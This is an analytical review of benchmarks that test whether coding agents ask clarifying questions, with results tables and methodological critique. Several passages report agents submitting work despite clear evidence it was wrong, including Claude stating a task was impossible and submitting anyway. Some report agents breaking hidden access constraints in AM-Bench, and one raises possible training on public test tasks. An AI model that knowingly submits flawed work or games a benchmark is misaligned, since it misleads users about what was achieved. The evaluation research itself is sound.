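The result is compatible with *SWE-Clar*, where agents did better if they asked all their questions before coding, because an agent can read before it asks. It can look through the database, ask which amount column the owner means, and then write a query. An agent that sends its questions before opening anything would miss most of HiL-Bench's database blockers.

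### The results from April 2026

Trinh and colleagues ran four models in SWE-agent, an open-source harness. They told each model that a knowledgeable person was available and that it should ask when it couldn't resolve something from its surroundings. The table compares the models' pass rates when they had every answer from the start and when they had to ask.

| Tasks | Model | Pass@3 with all answers | Pass@3 when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
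|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 4.5 |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 6.6 |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 1.7 |
| Database | GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 1.0 |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% | 4.7 |
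| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 2.7 |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% | 1.8 |
| Software | GPT-5.3 Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% | 1.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate over both domains, at 24%. With all the answers, it passed about 80%.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the models are limited by poor judgment rather than a lack of ability. The database results strongly support this, because all four models passed at least 86% of those tasks when given the answers. Three of the four still failed about a third of the software tasks with the answers, so some of their failures would have happened even if nothing had been missing. But weak coding can't explain a fall from 67% to 1% or 2% when the answers were withheld.

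The GPT models asked far too few questions. They asked between one and two per task, although tasks had almost four blockers on average and each question can resolve only one. Over half of their questions targeted a blocker. Claude asked about as often on software tasks as on database tasks, but only about a quarter of its software questions targeted a blocker, compared with more than half of its database questions.

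Multiplying the number of questions by precision and dividing by the number of blockers gives almost exactly the published recall for each model. For Claude on database tasks, for example, 4.5 × 0.543 ÷ 3.99 is 61%. If the models had often asked again about blockers they had already resolved, this result would be higher than their recall. So the loophole in Ask-F1 that rewards repeated questions probably had little effect on these scores.

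Trinh and colleagues suggest that software tasks are harder in this respect because models have learned so many common programming patterns. A model trained on thousands of parsers can easily guess what one should return after a failure, but is less likely to have a ready guess for what a particular company means by a "quick" pit stop. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it.

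### How each model family failed

Trinh and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify more than 3,600 failed runs by type. Its labels were very consistent when it repeated the job, with a kappa of 0.93, but that doesn't show they were correct. People checked random samples while developing the categories, but the paper doesn't report how often these checkers agreed with the model.

The GPT models mostly acted confidently on wrong beliefs. In one run, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges but dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another, it built a query around a column called `economic_resilience`, even though it had notes that the database contained no such column. Letting the models ask questions barely changed this, probably because a model that doesn't detect a gap has no reason to ask about it.

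Claude Opus 4.6 explored at length, used two to five times as much text as the other models, and often failed to finish. In database runs where it could not ask questions, 40 of its failures involved tool use, and in 33 of those it never took the essential step, such as running the query.

Claude also sometimes recognized that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues report in their announcement that this happened in 45% of its "alignment failures", runs in which the agent pursued the wrong goal or made something up. That figure is based on only 20 database runs. In the nine where it happened, Claude had no way to ask anyone.

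The runs in which Claude could have asked are better evidence of poor judgment. In those runs, eight of its 20 alignment failures were of the same type. But this type includes any run in which the agent submits work despite clear evidence that it is wrong, which GPT-5.3 Codex also did in 12 of its 34 alignment failures and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 11 of its 35. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible, which Trinh and colleagues saw no other model do.

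Gemini asked the most questions on database tasks, but many were too broad to get an answer. Trinh and colleagues write that the option to ask prompted Gemini to act, and that its actions were then mostly incorrect. They base this on percentages. Wrong tool settings rose from 38% of its tool-use failures to 82%. The counts give a better impression of Gemini:

| Gemini's tool-use failures on database tasks | Could not ask | Could ask |
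|---|---|---|
| Never took the essential step | 28 | 3 |
| Used a tool wrongly | 19 | 14 |
| Used tools in the wrong order | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 17 |

Wrong tool use made up a larger share of Gemini's failures only because the other kinds nearly disappeared. When Gemini could ask questions, it stalled much less and made slightly fewer mistakes with its tools.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that each model family has its own way of failing that persists across both domains. Their appendix only partly supports this. The models' failures were more alike on software tasks, and a manual review of the relevant software runs found none in which Claude called the task impossible.

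### Training a model to ask

If models fail because they don't notice gaps or don't act on them, training might help. Trinh and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, and behavior that earns rewards becomes more likely.

HiL-Bench's reward scheme gives a model 0.3 points for a question about a blocker, subtracts 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, and at the end adds the share of blockers found. On a task with four blockers, a question therefore raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new one, which encourages the model to ask quite freely.

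The researchers trained separate versions on 120 database tasks and 120 software tasks, then tested them on 30 other tasks from each domain. Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. Pass rates also rose, which is encouraging because the reward didn't depend on whether the final code worked.

Training in one domain also improved the questions in the other, though by less. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it couldn't resolve alone. But it may instead have learned to ask several specific questions whatever the task, in wording that the Llama judge accepts. That would help in both domains, because they use the same judge and every task has three to five blockers that meet the same criteria. Precision improved too, so the model didn't just ask more questions, but better wording could explain some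 of that improvement.

A test on fully specified tasks would help decide between these explanations. A model with the general skill should ask few questions there, while one that asks out of habit should ask several. A larger test would also help, since one task out of 30 changes the pass rate by more than three points.

### The leaderboard in December

By December 5, 2026, scores on Trinh and colleagues' leaderboard were far higher. Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 was first with 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33 and Grok 4.7 with 76.00. The gap between first and second was 2.34 points, or seven tasks, within the margins of error of about four points. The page's text still described Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model, with a pass rate of 24%, but the list gave it a score of 38.33.

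The page describes two measures, Ask-F1 and pass@3, but the scores in the list fit only pass@3. A score of 79.67% is 239 tasks out of 300, and 38.33% is 115 out of 300. The margins of error also match a standard formula for 300 pass-or-fail results. GPT-5.3 Codex's score in the list is 4.33, which is close to its pass@3 of 4% in the paper and far from its Ask-F1 of 28%.

So the list and the text use the same measure but give different results for the same model. A revised version of the paper covers more models than the original four, and eight of them also appear in the list. These eight are ordered here by recall.

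| Model | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Pass@3 in the paper | Score in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53% | 53% | 53% | 29% | 39.67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 50% | 42% | 27% | 41.67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% | 49% | 44% | 24% | 38.33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 48% | 43% | 20% | 35.33% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62% | 29% | 40% | 15% | 18.67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 25% | 34% | 9% | 9.67% |
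| GPT-5.3 Codex | 56% | 18% | 28% | 4% | 4.33% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 41% | 12% | 19% | 7% | 6.33% |

The four models that found about half the blockers gained 11 to 15 points between the two sets of results. The other four gained less than four points or lost a little. Trinh and colleagues don't explain the difference, but something probably changed that helps agents once they ask, such as a judge that accepts more valid questions, repairs to faulty tasks, or more steps to use the answers. If the tasks had become easier to solve by guessing, the models that seldom ask should have gained too.

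Whatever the cause, the rise from 24% to 80% overstates the improvement, because 14 of those 56 points come from the change in Opus 4.6's own score. Muse Wonder leads Opus 4.6 by 41 points in the December list, which is still a very large improvement if Scale tested both in the same way.

### Whether the new models ask better questions

The models at the top of the list have no published Ask-F1 scores. The highest published score is GPT-5.5's 53%. GPT-5.5 was also the first model to pass more of the software tasks (32%) than the database tasks (27%).

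Pass rates give a rough idea of recall, because an agent normally needs the answer to every blocker to pass. If Muse Wonder had the same independent chance of finding each blocker, that chance would have to be about 79% for it to pass 80% of the tasks within three attempts. For Claude Opus 4.6 on the April database tasks, the same calculation gives 63%, close to its measured recall of 61%. But for GPT-5.4 it gives 50%, more than twice the measured 23%, which may be because GPT-5.4 found every blocker in some tasks and almost none in others. So Muse Wonder's recall is probably high, but it could be far from 79%.

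A model's pass rate does not indicate its precision. In the paper's results, GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both passed about 20% of the tasks, but GLM's precision was 23% and Gemini's was 39%. The leaderboard page attributes GLM's result to asking fewer questions and making better use of the answers. However, the published figures imply that GLM asked more questions, with at least 6.8 per task for GLM and 4.6 for Gemini. The December leaders could likewise be asking a few good questions or many poor ones.

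Better coding probably accounts for part of the rise. Muse Wonder's score is about the same as the 80% that Opus 4.6 achieved in April with every answer supplied, so a model with the coding ability of early 2026 would have had to find nearly all the blockers to match it. Newer models may also work out some answers that the reference models couldn't, and so pass without asking.

Developers may also have trained their models to ask. The Qwen3 experiment shows that such training can work with only 120 tasks. On the product page *Muse Spark 1.3*, Meta writes that the model, which scored 66.89 on the leaderboard, "asks for input when needed". This suggests that Meta paid attention to the behavior, but the page doesn't describe the training.

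General ability doesn't seem to explain the ranking by itself. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 47.81 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 38.46, although "Flash" usually indicates a smaller, cheaper model. MiniMax M3.1 Flash scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored six or seven points lower than the versions before them. Some developers may have worked more than others on getting their models to ask questions, which could explain these differences.

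It's also possible that some models have trained on the test itself. Scale has released 200 of the 300 tasks, along with the software that runs them, and keeps the other 100 private. The leaderboard doesn't give separate scores for the two groups. If a model had memorized every public task and passed the private ones at the same rate as Opus 4.6, about 38%, it would pass 238 of the 300 tasks, one fewer than Muse Wonder did. There is no evidence that this happened, but the combined score can't rule it out.

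Some evidence suggests that the improvement is real. Ten developers have models above 55% on the leaderboard, so a leak at one company could not explain the general rise, though several companies could have used the public tasks. GPT-6 Astra also asked about roughly 84% of the hidden requirements in FDE-Bench, a separate set of tasks drawn from real customer projects. Separate scores on the 100 private tasks would show how much of the rise carries over to tasks the models can't have seen, and running the models without the option to ask would show how often they now pass by guessing.

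## Why the same model scores high on one test and low on another

Claude Sonnet 4.5 clarified 82% of the missing premises in ClarEval. On ClarifyCodeBench, without extended reasoning, it asked an average of 0.29 questions per task, or about 122 questions for 690 gaps. Its recall could therefore be no higher than 18%, even if every question had addressed a different gap.

GPT-5 also scores high on one test and low on another. GPT-5 Coder clarified 95% of the premises in ClarEval, but GPT-5 asked only 0.70 questions per task on ClarifyCodeBench, which limits its recall to about 43%. The harness can affect the score as much as the test does, since GPT-5 in Aider clarified only 40% of the premises in ClarEval.

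### How the two tests differ

| | ClarEval | ClarifyCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Ask if the request is ambiguous or lacks critical details, and don't guess | Ask a question if the request is ambiguous, otherwise return code |
| Questions per message | No limit | One |
| Length of the dialogue | Up to 5 turns | Up to 6 rounds |
| Output limit, in tokens (words or parts of words) | 512 | 1,024, or 8,192 with extended reasoning |
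| Request | A sentence or two in the published examples | A contest problem with its input format and limits |
| What is missing | The goal, the constraints or the exact terms | One to three facts |

The limit of one question per message can't explain most of the gap. A model that asked one key question on every ClarifyCodeBench task and then stopped would have a recall of 61%, but Claude wrote code without asking anything on at least 71% of the tasks.

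The output limit is also an unlikely cause. A model has no information about the limit unless its instructions mention it, so the limit shouldn't affect whether the model asks. If the limit cut off some replies before any code appeared, ClarifyCodeBench may have counted them as questions, but that would raise Claude's figure, not lower it.

The instructions and the size of the gaps are more plausible causes. A ClarEval version of the sorting request might be "Organize the orders." A ClarifyCodeBench version would fill half a page with details such as the input format and the maximum number of orders, and leave out only how to sort orders with equal amounts. That gap is probably harder to notice because the rest of the request looks complete, whereas the short request gives a model little to work with.

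Neither Li and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues tried the other benchmark's instructions on their own tasks, so their results can't separate these two causes. LHAW comes closer to separating them because Pu and colleagues added the same instructions to tasks from three sources. The table shows how often each model asked at least one question.

| Model | MCP-Atlas (outside tools) | TheAgentCompany (office work) | SWE-Bench Pro (code) |
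|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 can ask often or rarely under the same added instructions. On SWE-Bench Pro, it solved 79% of the shortened tasks without help, so it often didn't need to ask. But on the outcome-critical ones, it solved only 45% without help and 48% when it could ask, so it probably failed to ask many useful questions. The type of task may not be the only cause, because the tasks from each source also ran in a different harness.

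Pu and colleagues also compared MCP-Atlas tasks missing one piece of information with tasks missing two. Being able to ask helped all five models more when two pieces were missing, though for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the difference was under a point. The gains are in tasks solved, not questions asked, so they may mean only that the answers were more useful when more information was missing.

### The ability to find a gap and the tendency to ask

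A model can fail to ask about a missing requirement because it can't find the gap, or because it writes code without looking for one. A test that tells the model to look for gaps mainly measures its ability to find them. If the instructions are neutral, the score also depends on how likely the model is to ask unprompted.

ClarEval and LHAW both push models to ask clarifying questions. ClarEval's instructions include "Do not guess the user's intent if it is unclear." LHAW's instructions include a warning that "This task may be missing critical information" and that an automatic grader will look for exact answers. Fang and colleagues describe the ClarifyCodeBench prompt as offering a choice between asking and coding, which probably puts less pressure on the model to ask.

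Pu and colleagues tested the effect of such wording by running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same 100 MCP-Atlas tasks, three times each, and changing only what the instructions said about the user.

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 186 |
| Waiting in a live session to answer questions | 266 |
| Busy with other tasks, but available | 241 |
| Very busy, and not to be disturbed unless guessing would cause a factual failure | 124 |

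The model asked more than twice as many questions when the user was waiting as when the user was very busy. Its ability to find gaps presumably didn't change, so a sentence or two about the user's availability can have a large effect on the tendency to ask. The number of questions also depended on how much the missing information mattered. The model averaged 0.99 questions per run when the information was critical and the user was waiting, but 0.22 when it didn't matter and the user was very busy.

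The CONTRA tests show the difference between a model's ability to find gaps and its tendency to ask about them on ClarifyCodeBench's tasks. Fang and colleagues more than doubled GPT-5.5's recall by having it list and check possible questions first, so the model could find at least twice as many gaps as it normally asked about. But even the full list of checked questions covered only half of the missing facts, averaged over four models. ClarifyCodeBench's gaps therefore seem both harder to find than ClarEval's and less likely to prompt a question.

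Telling a model to look for gaps can also make it report gaps that aren't there. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) gave models both clear and ambiguous programming requirements and asked whether each was ambiguous. The models struggled to tell ambiguous requirements from complex but complete ones, and tended to label too many as ambiguous. GPT-4 flagged 43.9% of the vague requirements but found the vague part in only 15.2%. These models are old, but ClarEval can't show whether its firm instructions have a similar effect, because it has no tasks with complete requirements.

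### Whether extended reasoning helps

Some models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they reply. Fang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ClarifyCodeBench with and without this feature.

| Measure | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per task | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| TKQR | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Pass@1, incomplete tasks | 38.2% | 34.3% |
| Pass@1, complete tasks | 48.8% | 50.0% |

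Fang and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps models write code from complete requirements more than it helps them clarify incomplete ones. The evidence that it helps with complete requirements is very weak. All seven published pass rates on complete requirements are consistent with a set of 80 tasks, the number of complete tasks in the benchmark. If they come from that set, the rise from 48.8% to 50.0% means one more task passed.

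The evidence that reasoning doesn't make a model ask more questions is somewhat stronger, but it also comes from one model. With extended reasoning, that model asked roughly 21 fewer questions over the whole test, even though its output limit was eight times as high. GPT-5 ran only with reasoning, so its results can't be compared with a run without it. In ReqElicitGym, the benchmark of interviews about planned websites, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 also held much shorter interviews when they reasoned before each question.

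Fang and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model settles on an interpretation internally when it should ask the user. This is plausible, and they could test it by checking whether the model's written reasoning mentions the missing requirement. If it does, the model found the gap but did not ask about it.

### AM-Bench: five models in four harnesses

The tests so far mostly vary the model or the instructions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the model, the harness and the type of gap in the requirements together. The requests printed in the paper don't encourage the agent to ask, so the October 2026 results mainly reflect the agent's tendency to ask.

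The benchmark has 48 tasks in which agents use software tools to do things like set directory permissions, transcribe audio and report on access logs. Each task has a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing.

| Part of the task | Complete | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: summarize a file | Count the lines and submit the number | "Pick a suitable summary" | Only the file's location |
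| Context: write a sales report | Use the authoritative data, and submit it in a given format | Use the available sources | No guidance on sources or how to submit |
| Constraints: schedule a meeting | Don't open protected profiles or validation packets | Don't open clearly secret material, though tool descriptions present the profiles and packets as useful | No ban, and advice to use any such material that appears useful |

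Huang and colleagues ran five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3) in four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw). They ran each combination three times, for a total of 48 × 7 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 runs. GPT-5.5 identified the runs in which an agent asked the user for information or permission, and the researchers audited its labels. Nobody answered the agents' requests.

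The table shows the share of incomplete runs that contained a request.

| Model | Codex | NanoBot | NullClaw | OpenClaw | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.6% | 9.5% | 33.0% | 8.7% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.9% | 13.4% | 47.3% | 3.0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.2% | 4.6% | 10.0% | 5.6% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.1% | 9.6% | 10.5% | 19.4% | 13.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.7% | 10.4% | 32.1% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
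| Average | 10.7% | 9.5% | 26.6% | 8.5% | |

DeepSeek V4 Pro asked questions in 3% of its runs in OpenClaw and 47% in NullClaw, so a test in only one of these harnesses would give a misleading picture of how often it asks. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, asked more in OpenClaw than in NullClaw.

Request rates varied more by harness than by model, but only because of one unusual harness, NullClaw. Across all four harnesses, the standard deviation was 7.4 points between harnesses and 3.9 between models. Without NullClaw, these fall to 0.9 and 2.7, so the model matters more among the other three.

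Huang and colleagues don't identify what makes NullClaw different. It ran with tighter limits on what the agent could do alone, and the count includes requests for permission, which may explain part of the difference. NullClaw asked 17 points more often than the others on incomplete tasks and about 6 points more often on complete ones, so some of its extra requests were not responses to missing requirements. Codex ran in a non-interactive mode, which may have discouraged questions.

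### What answers would have gained in AM-Bench

Huang and colleagues count a run as a success only if the agent completes the task and obeys every constraint in the complete version, including any it never saw. They estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing the result of each run that contained a request with the same model and harness's success rate on the complete version of that task.

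When the goal was missing, agents asked in 31.8% of runs. Of the runs where they asked, 95.2% failed, while the matching runs with complete requirements succeeded 80.3% of the time. Answering the agents would therefore have turned about 24% of all missing-goal runs (0.318 × 0.952 × 0.803) from failures into successes.

| Gap | Runs with a request | Actual success | Estimated success with answers | Share of avoidable failures reached |
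|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% | 12.7% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% | 37.0% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% | 13.2% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% | 16.5% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% | 7.0% |
| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 4.2% |

*Success on the complete tasks was 76.5%. An avoidable failure is one that complete instructions would have prevented, judging by the matching complete runs.*

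The estimates are probably too high because they assume that one request recovers everything missing and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start. They also don't account for any constraint the agent broke before it asked. Even so, the estimated success rates are less than half the rate on complete tasks, mainly because agents asked so rarely.

An agent that stops without finishing may not have asked for help. When GLM-5.3 ran in Codex with a missing goal, 112 of 141 runs ended unfinished but without breaking a constraint. The agent asked for information in 55 of those runs and stopped without asking in the other 57.

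A missing constraint, unlike a missing goal, doesn't stop the agent from working. If the instructions leave out a ban on opening certain files, for example, the agent can open them and finish the task. Agents completed 77.5% of the tasks with missing constraints, slightly more than the 77.0% they completed with full instructions, but every completed run broke a hidden constraint. Agents asked questions in only 4.9% of runs, so answers could have prevented very few of these violations.

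The zero success rate doesn't show that the agents were careless. In the scheduling example, the request no longer contains the ban and includes advice to use any profile or validation material that appears useful, so a careful person would have little reason to ask whether that material was off limits. Huang and colleagues sensibly recommend that users state what an agent may access before they hand over a task.

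These results also help explain the difference in scores between ClarEval and ClarifyCodeBench. In AM-Bench, the same models in the same harnesses asked over six times as often when the goal was missing as when the constraints were. A third of ClarEval's items lack the goal, whereas ClarifyCodeBench usually removes a detail that a model can write code without but needs to pass the tests. But ClarEval's systems recovered about the same share of premises whether the goal or the constraints were missing. Firm instructions to ask may make the type of missing information less important.

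### HiL-Dynamics: instructions that work in one harness but not another

HiL-Bench originally ran every model in SWE-agent. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 27, 2026) ran the same tasks in commercial harnesses, including Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. With default settings, Codex had a pass@3 of 7% and Claude Code 3%. Both have built-in tools for asking the user questions but rarely used them. The paper notes that some harnesses strongly discourage or prevent questions once the agent has moved from planning to implementation.

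Later versions of the setup added a file of guidance on when and how to ask, stronger system instructions, and a separate tool for asking. The best of them raised Codex to 53% and Claude Code to 15%. The agents used the new tool much more effectively than the built-in ones, although the tools did much the same job.

Trinh and colleagues also tried changing specific parts of the guidance:

- One version of the guidance let the agent skip a question if it could find the answer in the code. Replacing this with a rule that implicit answers in the code were "not good enough" improved Claude Code's pass@3 by 22%, which must be a relative gain because its best score was 15%. The change did nothing for Codex.
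- Adding "MUST ask" and a warning that the agent would fail if it didn't ask, along with the stricter rule, took Codex from 7% to 53%. Its questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7 per attempt. Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions and reached 12%, below its best score.

Trinh and colleagues infer that Codex asks more when ordered to, while Claude Code asks more when its reason for not asking is removed. This fits the results, but Codex's increase is measured from its default score, so it includes the effects of the new tool and the rest of the guidance as well as the "MUST ask" wording. Codex also ran GPT-5.5 while Claude Code ran Opus 4.7, so the difference in how they respond to orders might come from the models rather than the harnesses.

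Earlier results suggest that the models alone don't explain the gap. Trinh and colleagues measured a pass@3 of 29% for GPT-5.5 and 27% for Opus 4.7 in SWE-agent, but the two models were 38 points apart with tuned instructions in their own harnesses. The comparison is rough because the new scores are consistent with either 150 or 300 tasks, so they may cover only half the benchmark.

GPT-5.5 also worked differently in the two harnesses. In SWE-agent it asked early and did little to check its work. In Codex it explored more before asking and often submitted its work despite visible errors.

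Codex's rise from 7% to 53% shows that GPT-5.5 could identify many more blockers than it asked about by default. HiL-Bench can't test whether the tuned instructions would suit everyday work, because it has no fully specified tasks on which they might produce needless questions.

### What a score can be attributed to

A difference between two scores can be attributed to the model only if the tasks, instructions and harness were the same. The HiL-Bench results in SWE-agent meet this condition. Claude Code's 15% and Codex's 53% don't, so each score measures the model, harness and instructions together. Even a fair comparison may hold only in the harness the researchers used, as the AM-Bench results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol show.

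The best evidence for the effect of instructions is the LHAW test in which only the description of the user changed. The best evidence for the effect of harnesses is AM-Bench's full grid of models and harnesses, together with the CONTRA comparison in which the same Qwen model asked about twice as many questions in OpenHands as in Claude Code. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) also found that coding harnesses made the same models' questions more effective, but the models then wrote worse requirement documents. With one type of simulated user, a quality score for the documents fell by 15% for Claude and 24% for GPT.

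The choice of harness may affect coding scores less than it affects how often an agent asks questions. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks, then repeated the runs unchanged. Where the difference between two harnesses could be given an upper limit, that limit was 2 to 5 points, and switching harnesses changed about as many results as rerunning the same one. There were exceptions, such as a harness that trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. A developer who chooses a harness by its coding score could therefore easily miss a large difference in how often the agent asks.

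Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 82% on ClarEval and at most 18% on ClarifyCodeBench, but this difference is weak evidence about the model itself. ClarEval gives firmer instructions and leaves larger, more obvious gaps in the requirements. Both probably contribute to the difference, but how much each contributes is unknown. Running ClarifyCodeBench's tasks with ClarEval's instructions would be an easy way to find out.

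## Whether asking leads to correct code

An agent's questions help the user only if the answers end up in the program. A benchmark can check this by running the same tasks under four conditions. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Condition | What the agent gets | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete request | All the requirements from the start | 80 |
| Incomplete request | The shortened request, with nobody to ask | 30 |
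| Dialogue | The shortened request and a simulated user | 50 |
| Answers supplied | The shortened request and every question and answer in the key | 75 |

This agent solves 50 fewer tasks when the request is missing information. When it can ask questions, it solves 20 of those 50, or 40%. It solves another 25 when it is given all the answers, so it could have solved them by asking better questions. It solves the remaining five when the request is complete but not when it receives the same facts as answers, so its difficulty there is in using what it knows.

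### ClarEval's test of GPT-4o

ClarEval's main results are scores for the questions models ask, not the code they write. In a separate test, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, write programs from incomplete requests and again after they supplied the missing information. Its pass@1 rose from 8.94% to 89.02%.

These percentages don't fit the benchmark's 750 problems. They do fit 164, the size of HumanEval.

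| Request | Pass@1 | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Missing goal | 9.76% | 16 of 164 |
| Missing premises | 10.37% | 17 of 164 |
| Ambiguous terminology | 6.71% | 11 of 164 |
| Clarified | 89.02% | 146 of 164 |

So the test seems to have left out LiveCodeBench, which supplies four fifths of ClarEval's problems. The 80-point gap also depends on how much information the rewriting removed, since nobody could reliably write the right program from a request to "process" a list of integers. When Akli and colleagues removed a single requirement from HumanEval problems, pass@1 fell by only 11.8 points on average.

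Li and colleagues conclude that ambiguous terminology is the most severe problem, but its results trail those of the other two types by only five or six problems out of 164, which could easily be chance. It would also be odd if vague wording did more harm than deleting the goal, since GPT-4o was told to keep the logic when it made the wording vague.

The test has no dialogue condition. It shows that GPT-4o needed the missing information, but it doesn't show that agents with higher ClarEval scores write better code. Li and colleagues leave the link between clarification skill and success in real development to future work.

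### ClarifyCodeBench's four conditions

Fang and colleagues ran all four conditions. Incomplete requests lowered every model's pass rate sharply. Pass rates recovered partly with dialogue and further with supplied answers, but stayed slightly below those for complete requests. The table shows the July 2026 pass rates after dialogue.

| Model | TKQR | Pass@1 after dialogue | Pass@1, complete requests | Shortfall in points |
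|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 27.2% | 35.0% | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 38.2% | 48.8% | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.30 | 39.1% | 50.0% | 10.9 |
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 0.21 | 41.1% | 52.5% | 11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 29.8% | 43.8% | 14.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning | 0.12 | 34.3% | 50.0% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.07 | 27.7% | 47.5% | 19.8 |

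A higher TKQR, the score for asking key questions early, tends to go with a smaller shortfall, but the correlation is only −0.55. With seven results, a correlation must reach about 0.75 in either direction to be statistically significant. TKQR hardly predicts the pass rate after dialogue (0.17), while the pass rate on complete requests predicts it fairly well (0.77). The result after dialogue depended more on how well a model codes than on how well it asks. This isn't surprising, since every model asked poorly, and a fairer test of TKQR would include some that ask well.

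The shortfalls are also uncertain. Judging by the figures, the pass rates on complete requests appear to come from the benchmark's 80 complete tasks. If so, some of the difference may be because those tasks are easier, and each of those pass rates has a margin of error of about 11 points.

Fang and colleagues suggest that supplying answers doesn't close the gap because a dialogue may present requirements less effectively than a full description. A full description puts each rule next to whatever it governs, while a dialogue requires the model to fit each answer into a request it first read without the rule. The deleted text may also have helped in ways a short answer doesn't, such as by giving a worked example.

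A missing fact can also do harm indirectly. In the problem about kicking down walls, one model wrote an efficient search when given the complete request. Without the rule about the edge of the map, its code copied the whole grid after every kick and ran out of time. Fang and colleagues think the missing rule made the model less confident about simplifying the problem.

### Three ways to fail

An agent can fail to notice a missing requirement, ask about it badly, or ignore the answer. All three can lead to the same failed test, so each needs to be measured separately.

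| Failure | Example with the sorting request | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticing | Sorts in ascending order without asking | How often the agent asks nothing about incomplete tasks, compared with how often it asks about complete ones |
| Not asking well | Asks "Any other requirements?" and learns nothing | Recall and precision of its questions |
| Not using the answer | Hears "largest first" and still sorts in ascending order | Results with all the answers supplied, compared with results from the complete request |

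The first measure has a blind spot, because an agent that stays silent may have noticed the gap and decided to guess.

*Ambig-SWE*, the 2025 benchmark of shortened bug reports, examines all three failures. To test whether agents notice missing information, one of its prompts told them that they could ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 still asked no questions on 44% of the incomplete reports, Claude Sonnet 3.5 on 81%, Claude Haiku 3.5 on 97%, and Qwen 3 Coder on all of them. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that read the code for longer before asking would appear to have missed the gap.

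To study the questions themselves, the researchers required the agents to ask some. They estimated how much an agent learned by measuring the distance between numerical representations of the text before and after the dialogue, where a larger distance means more new information. Qwen 3 Coder scored 0.179 with about six questions per report, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.171 with four. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.101 and asked broad questions, such as whether any workarounds existed.

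Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 learned almost the same amount (0.136 and 0.135), but Sonnet fixed 39.6% of the bugs and Haiku 26.8%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues take this as a sign that using information matters as much as getting it. But both models did similarly well relative to their own scores with complete reports, reaching up to 80% of those scores, so the gap probably has more to do with coding ability.

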